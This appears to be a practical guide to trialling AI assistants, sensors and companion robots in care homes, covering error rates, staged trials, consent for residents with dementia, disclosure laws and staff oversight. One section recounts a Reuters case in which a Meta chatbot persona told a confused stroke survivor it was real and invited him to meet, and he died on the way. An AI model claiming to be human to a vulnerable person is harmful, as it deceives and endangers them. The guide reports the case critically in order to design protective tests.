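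Some of these problems have simple fixes. Two participants with dementia had so much trouble saying "Alexa" that the researchers left them out of the accuracy analysis. A physical button would remove the need to say it. Slow speakers need the assistant to keep listening through longer pauses. Yes-or-no questions, like those in the ABC News report, leave fewer words to mishear, but they greatly limit what people can say.

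Cohn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who ran into errors early were less likely to use a system later, even after it improved. That is a good reason to find the obvious faults before any resident tries the assistant.

### What 99% reliability means over a day

Small error rates add up when a system repeats a task many times. If a robot completes 99% of its lifts and attempts 40 a day, the chance that all 40 succeed is 0.99^40, or about 67%. The robot therefore has about a 33% chance of failing at least once on any given day.

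RIKEN says care staff lift someone 40 times a day, but that is doubtful as an average for one worker. In its 2009 announcement, RIKEN said "several times a day", and its later announcements don't explain the change. Qian and colleagues timed 29 minutes of transfers a shift in one home, and 40 lifts in that time would average 43 seconds each. Forty lifts a day is more plausible for a robot that several workers share.

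The same calculation works for an AI assistant. In a home with 60 residents, an assistant that prompts staff at each resident's four daily medicine times would give 240 prompts a day. If 99.5% are correct, the home can expect 1.2 wrong prompts a day, or about 36 a month, and the chance of at least one on any given day is 70%. To get down to one a month, the assistant would have to be right 99.986% of the time.

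The expected number of errors depends only on the average error rate. The chance of a day without errors also depends on whether errors are independent, meaning that one error doesn't change the chance of another. People usually assume independence because it lets them multiply the probabilities and they rarely know how the errors are related. This is reasonable when the causes are unconnected, such as a cough during one request and a slammed door during another.

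But many errors in a care home share a cause. The assistant may mishear the same resident every day, or a network failure may stop every prompt at once. An average of 1.2 errors a day could mean that 30% of one resident's prompts are wrong while the other 59 residents' prompts are all correct, or that every prompt works for 199 days and all 240 fail on the 200th. The home would need to check on each resident to catch the first problem, and keep a paper backup for the second. A supplier's single accuracy figure would be the same in both cases, so a buyer should ask for errors broken down by person and by day.

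Short trials can't establish high reliability either. When a system makes no errors in a series of independent attempts, a common rule of thumb is that we can be 95% confident its error rate is no higher than three divided by the number of attempts. Forty perfect lifts would therefore be compatible with a failure rate of about 7%. To show that a prompting assistant makes no more than one error a month, the home would need about 21,600 prompts without a mistake, which would take 90 days.

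### A staged trial in a 60-resident home

The safest way to collect that much evidence is to start where mistakes cannot affect anyone. The plan below is for an assistant that first prompts staff about medicines and later answers residents' spoken questions and passes on their requests. No published trial has tested this exact sequence, so the durations and thresholds are judgements that a home should adapt to its own task. In this plan, a serious error is one that could hurt someone if nobody caught it, such as a prompt that names the wrong resident or dose, or a missed call for help.

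| | Silent running | Staff only | A few residents | Wider use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 4 weeks | 6 weeks | 8 weeks | 12 weeks, then monthly reviews |
| Entry condition | The assistant passes the test conversations and can read records but not change them | No serious errors in the last 14 days, and fewer than 1 minor error in 200 prompts | No serious error reached a resident in the last 4 weeks; six residents have agreed to take part; staff have tested the assistant with each one's voice | Staff have resolved every stop, and workers on all shifts have had training |
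| What the home logs | Every prompt beside the medicines chart, with the model version | The same, plus corrections, ignored prompts, outages and staff minutes | The same, plus misheard and repeated requests, refusals, distress and the time until a person responds | The same, broken down by resident and shift |
| Who can stop it | The nurse running the trial or the manager | Any nurse or care worker on shift | The same, plus the resident or a relative | The same |
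| What triggers a stop | Any serious error | A serious error that reaches a resident, the same minor error three times in a week, or an outage without a working backup | Any earlier trigger, a missed call for help, or advice to change a medicine | Any earlier trigger, a cluster of errors, or an update without notice |

During **silent running**, the assistant produces prompts that care staff never see. Software can compare them with the medicines chart, and a nurse looks into every mismatch. The nurse should also check about 20 matching prompts a day against the original prescriptions, because the assistant and the chart may share a mistake. This stage does not use residents' conversations. Staff can act out difficult requests instead, so the home does not record anyone without their consent.

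If the assistant makes a serious error, it goes back to the supplier and the 14-day count restarts. By the rule of thumb above, an assistant that gets through two weeks without a serious error could still make one about every five days, so staff should keep giving medicines from the chart in every later stage.

The **staff-only stage** tests how people respond to the prompts, which silent running cannot do. It should cover nights, weekends and agency workers. Even a correct prompt can be useless if it arrives while the only nurse on the floor is helping someone who has fallen. The log of staff minutes will also be needed to calculate net staff time, which is the minutes saved minus those spent preparing, supervising, correcting and maintaining the system.

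The first six residents should include people who speak quietly, repeat themselves or have dementia, although a home will be tempted to choose the most talkative and technically confident. Each resident must have given consent, or the home must have followed the proper process for people who cannot. If a resident refuses or shows signs of distress, the home should stop using the assistant with that person immediately, whether or not the rest of the trial continues.

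A trial with six residents can miss a common problem, however many conversations they have. If the assistant could not follow the speech of ten of the 60 residents, six chosen at random would include none of those ten about 32% of the time. Use should therefore expand by no more than about ten residents every two weeks, with a voice test for each new user. A trial like this can find faults, but it cannot show whether residents are better off, because it has no control group.

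Anyone on shift should be able to stop the assistant without proving that something is wrong. The manager and the nurse running the trial should decide together whether to restart it, once they know the cause. Some limits should also work even if no one notices a problem. AIREC has an emergency stop that triggers when its balance moves outside a 12 cm square, whatever the trained controller commands. An assistant needs similar limits enforced outside the language model, such as read-only access to medicine records and an hourly cap on the messages it sends.

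### Retesting after updates

The contract should require advance notice of model updates and, if possible, let the home stay on the old version while it tests the new one. The home should repeat all the test conversations several times each and compare the new answers with the old ones. The new version should then run silently for a week while staff keep using the old one. If the supplier can't run both, the assistant should go back to staff-only use for that week, with a nurse checking every prompt against the chart before anyone acts on it.

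A week gives 1,680 prompts, which is enough to reveal a large drop in reliability but not a small one. Even if the new version makes no errors that week, its long-run rate could plausibly be one error every two or three days. The full four weeks of silent running should therefore start again after a major change, such as a new speech recogniser or permission to do something new. Residents whose speech was hard to recognise before should be the first to repeat the voice test, if they agree, because an update that improves average performance can still make the assistant worse for them.

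A new records system, different microphones or rewritten instructions can change what the assistant does, just as changes by the supplier can. A short daily check with 20 fixed questions would help catch unannounced changes. The questions should include some that the assistant previously got wrong. Before the morning medicine round, a nurse should look at any answer whose meaning has changed.

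## Obtaining and renewing consent

Once staff have tested an assistant among themselves, the home needs residents' agreement before the assistant speaks to any of them. A signature on the admission form is not enough for residents with dementia, who may not understand what the assistant is, or may understand and agree but later forget.

### How the law decides whether someone can agree

Capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which covers England and Wales, has an unusually clear test for it. Under section 3, people are unable to make a decision if they cannot do any one of the following:

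- understand the information relevant to the decision
- retain that information
- use or weigh it in making the decision
- communicate the decision, by talking, signing or any other means

Under another section of the Act, the inability to decide must be caused by an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. The law presumes that adults have capacity unless someone shows that they probably do not. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* call section 3 a "functional" test because it looks at how the person makes the decision. Neither a diagnosis of dementia nor a choice that staff think unwise is therefore enough to show that a person lacks capacity.

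The Act also expects explanations to suit the person, for example through simple language or pictures. If a resident cannot follow a supplier's privacy notice, the notice may be too hard to follow, and her difficulty is weak evidence that she lacks capacity. Someone who can retain the information only for a short time may still be able to decide, so a resident who understands a bed sensor at ten o'clock and has forgotten it by lunch may have made a valid decision. The relevant information includes the foreseeable consequences of saying yes, saying no and not deciding, so someone has to explain how staff would check on her without the sensor.

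Mind's *Mental Capacity Act 2005* explains that capacity can vary with the time and the type of decision. A resident may be able to decide whether to chat with a talking doll but not whether to let a company keep recordings of her voice.

In England and Wales, families need legal authority to sign for a relative who lacks capacity, though they often assume they don't. This authority comes from either a lasting power of attorney for health and welfare, which the person granted while they still had capacity, or a court appointment as deputy. If no one has this authority, whoever is providing the care, often the home itself, usually makes the decision. Either way, as Age UK notes, the decision must be in the person's best interests. The decision-maker has to consider the person's past and present wishes, feelings and values, consult the people close to them, and consider whether they may regain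 capacity in time to decide for themselves. For example, a resident's lifelong refusal to own a mobile phone is useful evidence about whether she would want a talking companion.

A home that has already paid for a device has an interest in deciding that residents would benefit from it, so the person who makes the best-interests decision should not be the one who chose the product. According to East Sussex County Council's *A guide to the Mental Capacity Act 2005*, an independent advocate must be involved in decisions about serious medical treatment or a long stay elsewhere for people who have no family or friends to help. This requirement does not cover companion robots, so outside scrutiny is unlikely unless the home arranges it.

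A resident who lacks capacity can still show assent, meaning willingness in words or behaviour. In research, the Act generally requires researchers to stop doing anything to which the person appears to object. In ordinary care, the person's present wishes are one factor among several. Nobody needs a companion robot to stay safe, so a home should treat any objection to one as final. An objection to a fall sensor is harder to resolve, because respecting it may leave the person at greater risk.

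Staff can wrongly conclude that a resident has assented, or that they haven't. Hundt (2024), in *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?*, reviews an ethnography of Japanese eldercare and argues that its descriptions of residents suggest they responded better to PARO, the robotic seal, than the care team thought. A note that a resident "held it for ten minutes, then pushed it away" is more useful to the next shift than "enjoyed it".

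### Four separate permissions

A single product may talk, monitor, store data and act for its user, all under one consent form. A care home should ask for consent to each of these functions separately.

| Permission | A question for the resident | What a yes does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Being talked to | Would you like to talk with this machine? | Recording the conversation |
| Being monitored | May a sensor tell staff when you get out of bed? | Camera images, or alerts to relatives |
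| Having data stored or reused | May the company keep recordings of your voice? | Using them to train new models |
| Letting an agent act | May it book the hairdresser for you? | Spending money, messaging family or changing care |

The permissions differ in how easily a resident can take them back. A conversation ends when someone switches off the assistant. A supplier can delete a recording, but if it has already trained a model on that recording, deleting the recording will not remove its effect on the model. An agent can't unsend a message telling a daughter not to visit. The harder a permission is to reverse, the more carefully staff should check that the resident understands it.

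An agent's permission to act should also last only as long as the resident can supervise it. In English law, an ordinary power of attorney ends when the person who gave it loses capacity, and only a lasting power continues. It would be strange for software to keep authority that a human attorney would lose under an ordinary power. According to East Sussex County Council, a court-appointed deputy must be an adult relative, friend or professional. If a resident can no longer check what the agent does, the home should suspend its permissions until someone with legal authority, or the person responsible for a best-interests decision, has reviewed them.

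### How robot programmes asked, and what people accept

Researchers usually ask for consent more formally than care providers do. In *Exploring the Presence of Humanoid Social Robots at Home*, the researchers gave participants an information sheet and obtained written consent before collecting data. They also loaded each older person's profile, favourite songs, medicine times and next medical appointment into the robot. Written consent of this kind may be enough for a study, but in everyday use a care home would also need to say who can see those details and when it will delete them.

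Practice outside research is more mixed. People offered GPS trackers in the British programme could refuse them, and some did, but some care homes have made night checks without asking residents.

The largest survey on the subject comes from Japan. Chiba University's *Are We Ready for Robot Caregivers?* (2025) reports that researchers surveyed 4,890 older adults, relatives, care staff and robot developers about home-care robots and personal data. The reported results come from 1,122 actual or potential users and 83 developers, about a quarter of that total, and the university does not explain the difference.

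About 80% of users would share data such as vital signs and voice recordings with healthcare professionals for research, but only 40–50% would share it with robot companies. So at least three in ten would share it with the professionals but not with the companies. If one consent form covers both, these people have to either refuse research they support or accept a use they object to.

The survey is weaker evidence about what care home residents would accept. People under 65 were the most willing to use a robot, and most residents are much older. The questions were also about possible future use, which is easier to approve of than a camera above one's own bed. The word "robot" is ambiguous too. *A comparative study to elucidate factors explaining willingness to use home-care robots*, an earlier survey in Japan, Ireland and Finland by some of the same researchers, included systems that monitor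 older people and their surroundings in the term. Someone could therefore say yes while picturing a friendly machine, and only later learn that the robot they had approved of was a sensor.

Other surveys have the same limitation. For *UNRAQ*, 720 people, 273 of them aged 60 or over, rated possible functions of a social robot. On average, 90% agreed with statements about its assistive role, and medicine reminders and emergency calls were among the most popular functions. Those functions depend on health information or monitoring, and respondents might have liked that less if asked about it directly.

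*The Care-Dependent are Less Averse to Care Robots* suggests that people who need care are not especially hostile to care robots. It also cites a review which found that studies using actual robots were more likely to report positive attitudes than studies of hypothetical ones. A short supervised trial is therefore a better basis for a decision than a leaflet, though novelty may make the person's first answer too favourable.

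### Roommates, visitors and staff

A microphone in a shared room records at least two people, and perhaps only one has agreed. If the roommate lacks the capacity to consent, the home needs a separate decision in the roommate's best interests, and it will struggle to explain how being recorded benefits them. The home should choose a device that leaves the roommate out, such as a mattress sensor or an assistant that listens only while someone holds down a button. If that is impossible, the home should keep the microphone out of the room.

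Visitors may not notice that a doll's microphone is on. A daughter who tells her mother about a divorce has not agreed to let a supplier store the conversation. A sign on the door helps, but visitors also need a physical switch to turn off the microphone, and staff should show them where it is.

Care workers have even less choice. A camera may film them washing a resident, and an alert log shows how long they took to arrive. Under British data protection law, an employer can rarely rely on employees' consent, because people who fear for their jobs cannot freely refuse. The home needs another legal basis. It should also agree with staff in advance what managers may use the logs for, because staff who expect to be disciplined for slow responses have a reason to silence alerts.

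Sayuri Suwa, who led the Japanese surveys, told the University of Tokyo (2023) that older people, relatives, care staff and developers were not discussing privacy or the proper use of personal information from care robots, including monitoring cameras.

### Is it wrong to let someone believe that a machine cares?

A resident may agree to a companion robot in the false belief that it cares about them. Robert and Linda Sparrow argued in *In the hands of machines?* (2006) that a robot cannot care about anyone, so a person who feels cared for by one is mistaken. They reasoned that most people want others to care about them, and that merely believing somebody does is a poor substitute. They concluded that replacing human company with a simulation is unethical, even if the person seems happier.

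Amanda and Noel Sharkey were more cautious in *Granny and the robots* (2012). They listed deception and infantilisation among the risks of robot care, alongside reduced human contact and loss of privacy and control. But they thought careful use could improve older people's lives, so the risks had to be weighed against the benefits.

Defenders of companion robots reply that a frightened person who calms down has benefited, even if the comfort rests on a false belief. Many users also know that the robot is a machine and enjoy pretending otherwise, as adults do at a puppet show. Care workers already tell comforting untruths, as when the London staff told a distressed man that his wife would take him home in the morning.

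A resident with dementia may believe that PARO is a live animal. She might stroke it, wrap it in a towel and ask whether it has had its dinner. The defence based on pretence doesn't apply, because she isn't pretending. But the Sparrows' objection gives staff little reason to keep correcting her, because each correction may upset her and she may forget it within minutes.

The comfort argument works here only if the seal does her little harm. It fails if she gives the seal her own dinner or lies awake worrying about it. It also fails if staff visit less often because she is quiet, which is the outcome the Sparrows feared most. Staff benefit when she is quiet, so they are not neutral judges of whether the seal is good for her. Her relatives may know whether she would once have found the scene charming or humiliating.

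On balance, staff can let her enjoy the seal without correcting her, as long as it does not replace human company. They should not tell her it is alive or use it to make her cooperate, for example by saying the seal wants her to have a bath. If she sincerely asks what it is, they can say it is a soft toy that moves and ask whether she would like to hold it.

The objection is much stronger against a talking companion. PARO only makes seal noises, so if a widow believes that it loves her, the belief comes mostly from its appearance and from her. A language model can tell her that it loves her, remember her late husband's name and suggest what she should do next. If making her happy were enough to justify this, it would also justify a voice that claimed to be her daughter, which is a good reason not to rely on comfort alone.

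### The man who asked whether a chatbot was real

*Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025), a Reuters investigation, describes what can happen when someone acts on such a claim. Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old former chef in New Jersey, had never fully regained his mental focus after a stroke. He had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood, and his wife had booked a dementia screening, but the first appointment was three months away.

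He began chatting on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot persona. His first message was the letter T. The chatbot flirted with him, and he told it that he had had a stroke and was confused. It suggested meeting. When he asked repeatedly whether it was real, it answered "I'm REAL", and it later gave him a New York address and a door code.

His wife and daughter tried to talk him out of the trip, and his wife hid his phone. The police said they could not stop him, but they persuaded him to carry a tracking tag. On the evening of 25 March 2025 he hurried off to catch a train, fell near a car park and injured his head and neck. He died three days later.

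Meta had put a notice at the top of the chat disclosing that the chatbot was AI, but the first few messages pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" remained in small type under the chatbot's name, beside a blue tick that Meta uses to mark a profile as authentic. When the user asked the chatbot directly whether it was AI, it gave the wrong answer.

A single notice at the start is therefore a weak safeguard for someone with memory or attention problems. It can disappear before the person needs it, and a later message can contradict it. One case isn't enough to establish how often this happens or whether a better notice would have kept the man at home. His daughter thought he would probably have been deterred from going if the chatbot had not claimed to be real.

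The problem also went beyond a single faulty reply. Meta's internal standards for chatbots, which ran to more than 200 pages, did not restrict them from claiming to be real people or proposing to meet. Meta declined to comment on the death. Four months after the death, its chatbots were still telling a Reuters reporter that they were real.

Before any resident uses an assistant, a home can test whether it tells a confused person that it is an AI. The tester should say that they have had a stroke and feel confused, talk for a while, and then ask whether the assistant is a real person. If it answers correctly in all 60 of 60 independent conversations, the home can be about 95% confident that it answers wrongly less than 5% of the time. A single wrong answer should rule it out for companionship until the supplier has fixed the fault.

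### What the law requires in December 2026

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation. The ban applies only to systems that materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It might cover a doll that persuaded a lonely woman to give away her savings, but probably not one that told her it missed her.

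The Act and two American state laws also require disclosure to adults.

| Law | Notice required for adults | Weakness for a resident with dementia |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duty from August 2026 | That they are dealing with AI, by the first interaction, unless this is obvious | No general duty to repeat the notice |
| New York, Article 47, from November 2025 | That they are not communicating with a human, at the start (at most once a day) and every three hours | The notice follows a clock, so it may not come when the person asks |
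| California, SB 243, from January 2026 | That the chatbot is not human, if a reasonable person would be misled | A reasonable person may see through something that a confused resident believes |

Under the EU duty, whether something is obvious depends on how it would appear to a reasonably observant person. But according to the Act's recitals, developers should take account of people who are vulnerable because of age or disability if the system is meant for them.

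The New York duty, set out in New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025), improves on a single notice but might not have helped Wongbandue much. His whole exchange with the chatbot was about a thousand words long, so he may never have reached a three-hour reminder. A notice at the start of each day's chat would have been more useful, though the chatbot could still have contradicted it soon afterward.

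California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025) imposes a narrower duty for adults. It required reminders every three hours only for users the operator knew were children. In September 2026 the governor signed *SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026), which amends the law by replacing the provisions on known minors with a longer set of child-safety rules, most of them effective from July 2027. The notice for adults is unchanged.

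New York also passed a stronger law for children, which the governor signed on 28 October 2026. As LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, it takes effect on 1 January 2027 and bans chatbot features such as pretending to be human. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), the ban also protects users whose age the company has not checked. California's new law similarly requires operators to either determine a user's age or give everyone the protections for children, which include measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to be human or to have emotions. An 84-year-old could therefore have these protections until the company confirms her age.

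Care homes should also check whether they have duties of their own. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* defines an AI companion as a system that remembers past interactions, asks unprompted questions about emotions and keeps up a personal dialogue. This probably covers many talking companions but not software that drafts care records. An "operator" is anyone who operates or provides the companion for a user, so a home that gives one to a resident could qualify. California's definition is similarly broad. A contract should specify who issues the notices, and the home should get legal advice before relying on it.

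### A consent procedure

The procedure below goes further than these disclosure laws, because a lawful notice can still leave a resident confused. The dates are judgement calls. Homes outside England and Wales will need to adapt the steps to local law.

1. **Choose the time and the person.** A care worker whom the resident trusts should ask when the resident is rested, comfortable and wearing any glasses or hearing aids. Nobody from the supplier should be present.
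2. **Ask about one permission at a time.** Start with conversation, and leave stored data and agents for another day.
3. **Show the device.** Let the resident try it for about five minutes while the care worker stays.
4. **Check understanding.** Ask the resident to say what the device is, what it will do and what will happen if they refuse.
5. **Use the legal process if the resident lacks capacity.** Look for an attorney or deputy with the right authority. If there is none, someone who did not choose the product should make and record a best-interests decision.
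6. **Record each answer separately.** Include the resident's own words, the date and time, and the software version.

For a talking assistant, the care worker might say:

> "This is a computer that can talk. It isn't a person, and it isn't alive. You can chat with it about music or the news, but it sometimes gets things wrong. You can say no, and you can change your mind whenever you like. If you say no, I'll still come and sit with you after lunch. Would you like to try it for five minutes while I stay here?"

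The care worker should then ask the opposite question, such as "Would you rather I took it away?" If a resident says yes to both questions, staff can't rely on either answer and should try again another day.

**Signs of refusal** include pushing the device away, covering it, turning towards the wall, leaving the room, or becoming tense or tearful when it speaks. Staff should not treat silence as agreement. If they see one of these signs, they should switch off a companion and not offer it again that day. After two refusals in a week, they should stop using it until someone has reviewed the decision with the resident and, where appropriate, their family. If the device is a safety sensor, staff should first try a less intrusive one or agree on in-person checks.

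The home should ask for consent again after one week, after one month and then every three months. It should also ask after a hospital stay, a change of room or a marked change in the resident's health. A new voice, a new use of data or a new power to act needs a new decision, even if the supplier calls it a routine update. Each time staff switch the assistant on, they should briefly say what it is, and the assistant should answer truthfully whenever someone asks. A card beside it can say the same thing in letters large enough to read from bed.

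**An equal alternative** meets the same need at no extra cost to the resident, and staff treat her no worse for choosing it. Someone who declines a talking companion could have regular time with a volunteer, and someone who declines spoken reminders from a device could get them from a care worker. A resident who declines a bed sensor could have night checks at times she has agreed to, because hourly visits that wake her would punish her for refusing. If the home cannot afford the alternative, residents do not have a free choice, and the home should reconsider whether it can offer the device.

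### When capacity comes and goes

Suppose a resident, Mr Ellis, has a form of dementia that leaves him clear on most mornings and confused by late afternoon. On Tuesday morning, a care worker explains the assistant to him. He says that it is "a radio that answers back" and that he can turn it off. She asks again on Thursday morning, and he gives the same answers. He has forgotten the first conversation, but that does not invalidate either decision.

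He agrees to conversation and a bed sensor but refuses to let the company keep recordings. He will let the agent propose hairdresser appointments but not contact his son, with whom he has quarrelled. The care worker also asks what he would like to happen in the evenings, when he is often confused. He says staff should switch the assistant off if it upsets him but leave the sensor on, because he is afraid of lying on the floor all night. She writes this down and he signs it. The statement does not bind staff as a valid advance refusal of medical treatment would, but anyone who later makes a best-interests decision for him must take it into account.

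At seven that evening he mistakes the assistant's voice for his dead brother's and asks it to ring his son. The assistant should say that it is a computer and alert a care worker. It should not place the call, because he refused permission for this when he was able to weigh the decision. The call can wait, so the care worker sits with him and asks about it again in the morning, when he may have changed his mind. If he seems frightened of the voice, she switches it off without waiting for him to say so clearly.

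Later he pulls at the sensor and says he wants it gone. His morning statement is a reason to keep it, but his distress now also counts. The care worker could move the sensor out of sight if it still works there, or remove it for the night and agree to look in on him instead. She should record her choice and why she made it. If he objects on several evenings, the morning statement no longer reflects his wishes well enough, and the home should discuss the sensor with him again before the next renewal date.

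A confused resident can still stop optional uses of the agent, such as conversation, but cannot give it new permissions. The home should enforce this in the software settings, so that a request from Mr Ellis at midnight cannot extend what the agent may do.

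## Assigning oversight by staff

A bed sensor protects a resident only if somebody comes when it goes off. Similarly, an AI agent that passes on requests or drafts records needs a named person who receives its output and has the time and authority to act on it. Homes with monitoring devices have been arranging this for several years, mostly on night shifts.

### From the sensor to the bedside

Suppose Mr Ellis, who agreed to a bed sensor, sits up at two in the morning. Software messages a care worker's phone when the sensor's reading passes a threshold, such as four seconds without his weight on the mattress. She decides whether she can leave the person she is helping, walks to Mr Ellis's room and finds out what he needs. She records what happened so that the day staff can tell a trip to the toilet from a false alarm caused by him turning over.

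Any of these steps can fail. In its 2025 survey, the health ministry asked 2,705 services that still use monitoring devices what problems they had using them. Of these services, 32% doubted the devices' accuracy, 13% said the extra information made it harder to see what to deal with first, 7% had trouble deciding who was responsible for responding, and 6% had no arrangements for responding.

Only 35% of these services checked their devices for faults on a regular schedule, and one in eight never checked. When no alerts arrive, staff in the staff room can't tell whether a sensor has failed or the night is quiet. As a simple weekly test, a staff member can lie on the bed, get up and time how long someone takes to arrive.

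The ministry collected managers' opinions but did not count false alerts, so the services that doubted their devices may have had poor sensors or only a few memorable errors. A home can get its own figures in about two weeks. After each alert, the care worker taps "needed help" or "did not need help", and staff also note every time they find someone in difficulty without an alert. The taps give the false-alert rate, and the notes give a rough minimum for missed events, since staff will not find all of them.

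### Why most alerts are false

Even an accurate sensor produces mostly false alerts, because most residents need nothing for most of the night. Suppose a home has 60 residents, and five events a night need a response. If the sensors detect 95% of these events, staff get 4.75 real alerts a night. If each resident also sets off an average of 0.5 false alerts, staff get 30 false ones, so only 14% of the roughly 35 alerts are real. Over a ten-hour night, a phone goes off every 17 minutes on average, and the sensors still miss about one event every four nights.

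Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the software waits one second before sending an alert, it will catch residents who get up quickly, but it will also send alerts when someone rolls over. If it waits ten seconds, it will send fewer false alerts, but a resident may fall before the alert goes out. The table compares three settings for the same home. All the rates are illustrative, including the share of alerts that staff answer promptly, which I assume falls as alerts become more frequent.

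| Setting | Events detected | False alerts per resident | Alerts a night | Share that are real | Alerts answered promptly | Events a night without prompt help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 99% | 1.5 | 95 | 5% | 70% | 1.5 |
| Middle | 95% | 0.5 | 35 | 14% | 95% | 0.5 |
| Strict | 80% | 0.1 | 10 | 40% | 99% | 1.0 |

The sensitive setting misses almost nothing, but it leaves the most residents waiting because staff stop answering its alerts. It would do better than the middle setting only if staff promptly answered more than 91% of the alerts, which arrive about every six minutes. The sensitive setting will look best if a supplier quotes only the detection rate.

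Some residents will probably also set off more false alerts than others. Staff at one facility with a sensor on every bed told the health ministry that some residents set off alerts so often that staff had to keep going back to their rooms. The facility used a subsidy to add some cameras so that staff could look into a room when an alert came. In the example above, if checking a screen let staff dismiss 20 of the 30 false alerts, they would make about 15 visits a night instead of 35, and a third of the 15 would be to someone who needed help.

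Using a camera to check alerts requires separate consent, and a worker can dismiss a real alert because the image is dark. I would first try changing the threshold for the few residents who cause most of the false alerts, with a longer delay for a restless sleeper and a shorter one for someone who has fallen twice this month. A nurse should approve and record each change. Otherwise the night staff may turn down the alert volume.

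### What Japanese services changed at night

In the ministry's survey, 40.4% of services had switched from fixed rounds to visiting residents according to their condition, which was the most common change. Services could give several answers: 35.8% made fewer rounds and 20.8% limited rounds to certain residents. Only 3.3% had cut the number of night staff, and 25.0% had left their rounds unchanged.

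Among the services that changed nothing, 58% judged that their residents' condition did not allow a change, and 24% cited staff reluctance. Some may also have had too few devices, since only a third of services with monitoring had enough to cover every resident.

Sensors have mostly reduced night rounds rather than replaced them. For residents who need night visits, 78% of services still made regular rounds, usually every two or three hours, while 20% visited only when a sensor or something similar prompted them. The remaining rounds are a backup for events that sensors miss. If a resident's fall went undetected, they would wait an hour on average and two at most with rounds every two hours, but might wait until breakfast with no rounds.

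Answering alerts does not always reduce visits, and 20.5% of services said it had increased them. However, 46% agreed that residents slept better after the service revised its rounds, though this is the managers' impression and nobody measured sleep.

Many services changed their rounds without changing what happens in an emergency. 64% kept the same arrangements for calling in extra staff. 54% knew of safety problems at night, but only 35% of those services were doing anything about them. A home that gives an AI agent some of its night work could easily make the same mistake, because reorganising the shift takes months, much longer than deciding to buy the software.

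### Japan's rule on running with fewer staff

Since April 2024, Japan has let one type of care home, legally a "specified facility", run with fewer staff if it uses technology. The normal minimum is one full-time nurse or care worker for every three residents who need long-term care. The relaxed minimum is 0.9 workers for every three, so a home with 60 such residents needs 18 full-time workers instead of 20.

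Two full-time workers cover about 80 hours a week, and having one person on every ten-hour night shift takes 70. If a home cut all of those hours at night, it could lose one worker from every night shift.

The safeguards are fairly strict. A home must use several technologies, divide tasks clearly between staff and have a committee that reviews safety. It must also try out the new way of working for at least three months at normal staffing levels, and show with data that care has not suffered and that staff have less to do.

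Few homes have used the rule. By mid-January 2026, the health ministry knew of 27 that had filed, out of roughly 6,100 of this type. Of 479 homes that had not filed, 39% said it was hard to use several technologies, 38% were not considering lower staffing, and 27% found it hard to show that quality did not drop and the burden on staff fell. Only 6.5% were considering lower staffing.

The main argument for the rule is that Japan will not have enough care workers, so homes must learn to provide safe care with fewer. One home that filed added an eight-hour night shift alongside its 16-hour one, and staff can now take naps. The ministry's interviews also describe older workers moving to support tasks during the day. Eight homes using the rule reported an average of 1.3 hours of overtime a month, compared with 4.7 in homes that receive a technology payment. But eight homes is a very small sample,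 and well-run homes are probably more likely to apply.

In November 2026, a council advising Japan's finance minister went further, asking the government to reduce the payments that reward homes for keeping more staff and to loosen their conditions. According to the newspaper Fukushi Shimbun, the council acknowledged that surveys had found no statistically significant link between care technology and productivity or wages, and attributed this partly to those payments. That explanation is plausible, but the same data would also fit a simpler one, that the devices do not save much work. Residents would bear the risk if the government loosened the rules before finding out which explanation is right.

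The argument against using technology to reduce staffing is that it can alert a worker that someone needs help but cannot give the help. This argument is central to a newer dispute over dementia group homes in Japan, which house up to nine residents in a unit and must have a night worker for each unit. On 26 November 2026, the health ministry proposed letting one worker cover two adjoining units. Care News Joint's *One Night Worker for Two Units in Dementia Group Homes* (2026) lists the conditions, which include sprinklers, support from nurses at night, arrangements for outside help in an emergency, and bed, motion or door sensors that alert staff.

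Several members of the ministry's advisory committee objected that one person could not cope with two emergencies at once or take a proper break. The member representing people with dementia and their families firmly opposed the plan. Others supported it, and some suggested testing the sensors' effect on safety while keeping the current staffing rules.

A rough calculation supports the first objection. At the event rate in the earlier example, 18 residents would need help 1.5 times a night in total. If each event takes half an hour and events occur at random, a second resident will need help before the worker has finished with the first on about 34 nights a year. Faster backup would reduce that number but better sensors would not, so the arrangements for outside help matter more than the list of devices.

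In its survey plan, the health ministry recognises that somebody must check whether specified facilities that use the 2024 rule maintain safety and care quality. The published summary compares their overtime and leave but gives no figures for falls or delayed responses. Until such figures exist, a home should keep its staffing unchanged while it introduces an AI agent, and make staffing decisions separately, using its own records of response times.

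### Four permission levels for an AI agent

A care home needs to decide what an agent may do without asking, just as it decides when a sensor should wake someone. Four levels of permission are enough for most purposes.

| Level | What the agent can do | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Find and quote information | Medication queries from staff |
| Draft | Write something that a person must save or send | New care notes |
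| Act after approval | Carry out one specific action once a person agrees | Family messages; corrections to existing records |
| Act alone | Act immediately and report it | Calling staff in an emergency |

The right level depends on whether staff can undo a mistake and how much harm a delay would do.

**Medication queries** should stay at the read level. The agent can show a nurse the current entry in the medicines chart, with its date and prescriber. It should quote the entry word for word, because a fluent summary can drop "not" or a decimal point. If a resident asks whether she has had her tablets, the agent should pass the question to the nurse, because a wrong "no" could lead to a second dose.

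**Record changes** need different levels of oversight for new notes and corrections. The agent drafts a new note, and the care worker who was in the room saves it. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *First Draft of Productivity Guidelines for Disability Services* (2026) reports that the health ministry's draft guidance takes a similar approach, which would have staff check records written by generative AI and leave the final decision to a person. Correcting an old entry is riskier because other staff may already have acted on it. The agent should therefore propose one correction at a time, show the old and new text side by side, and keep both. It should never have permission to change several residents' records at once.

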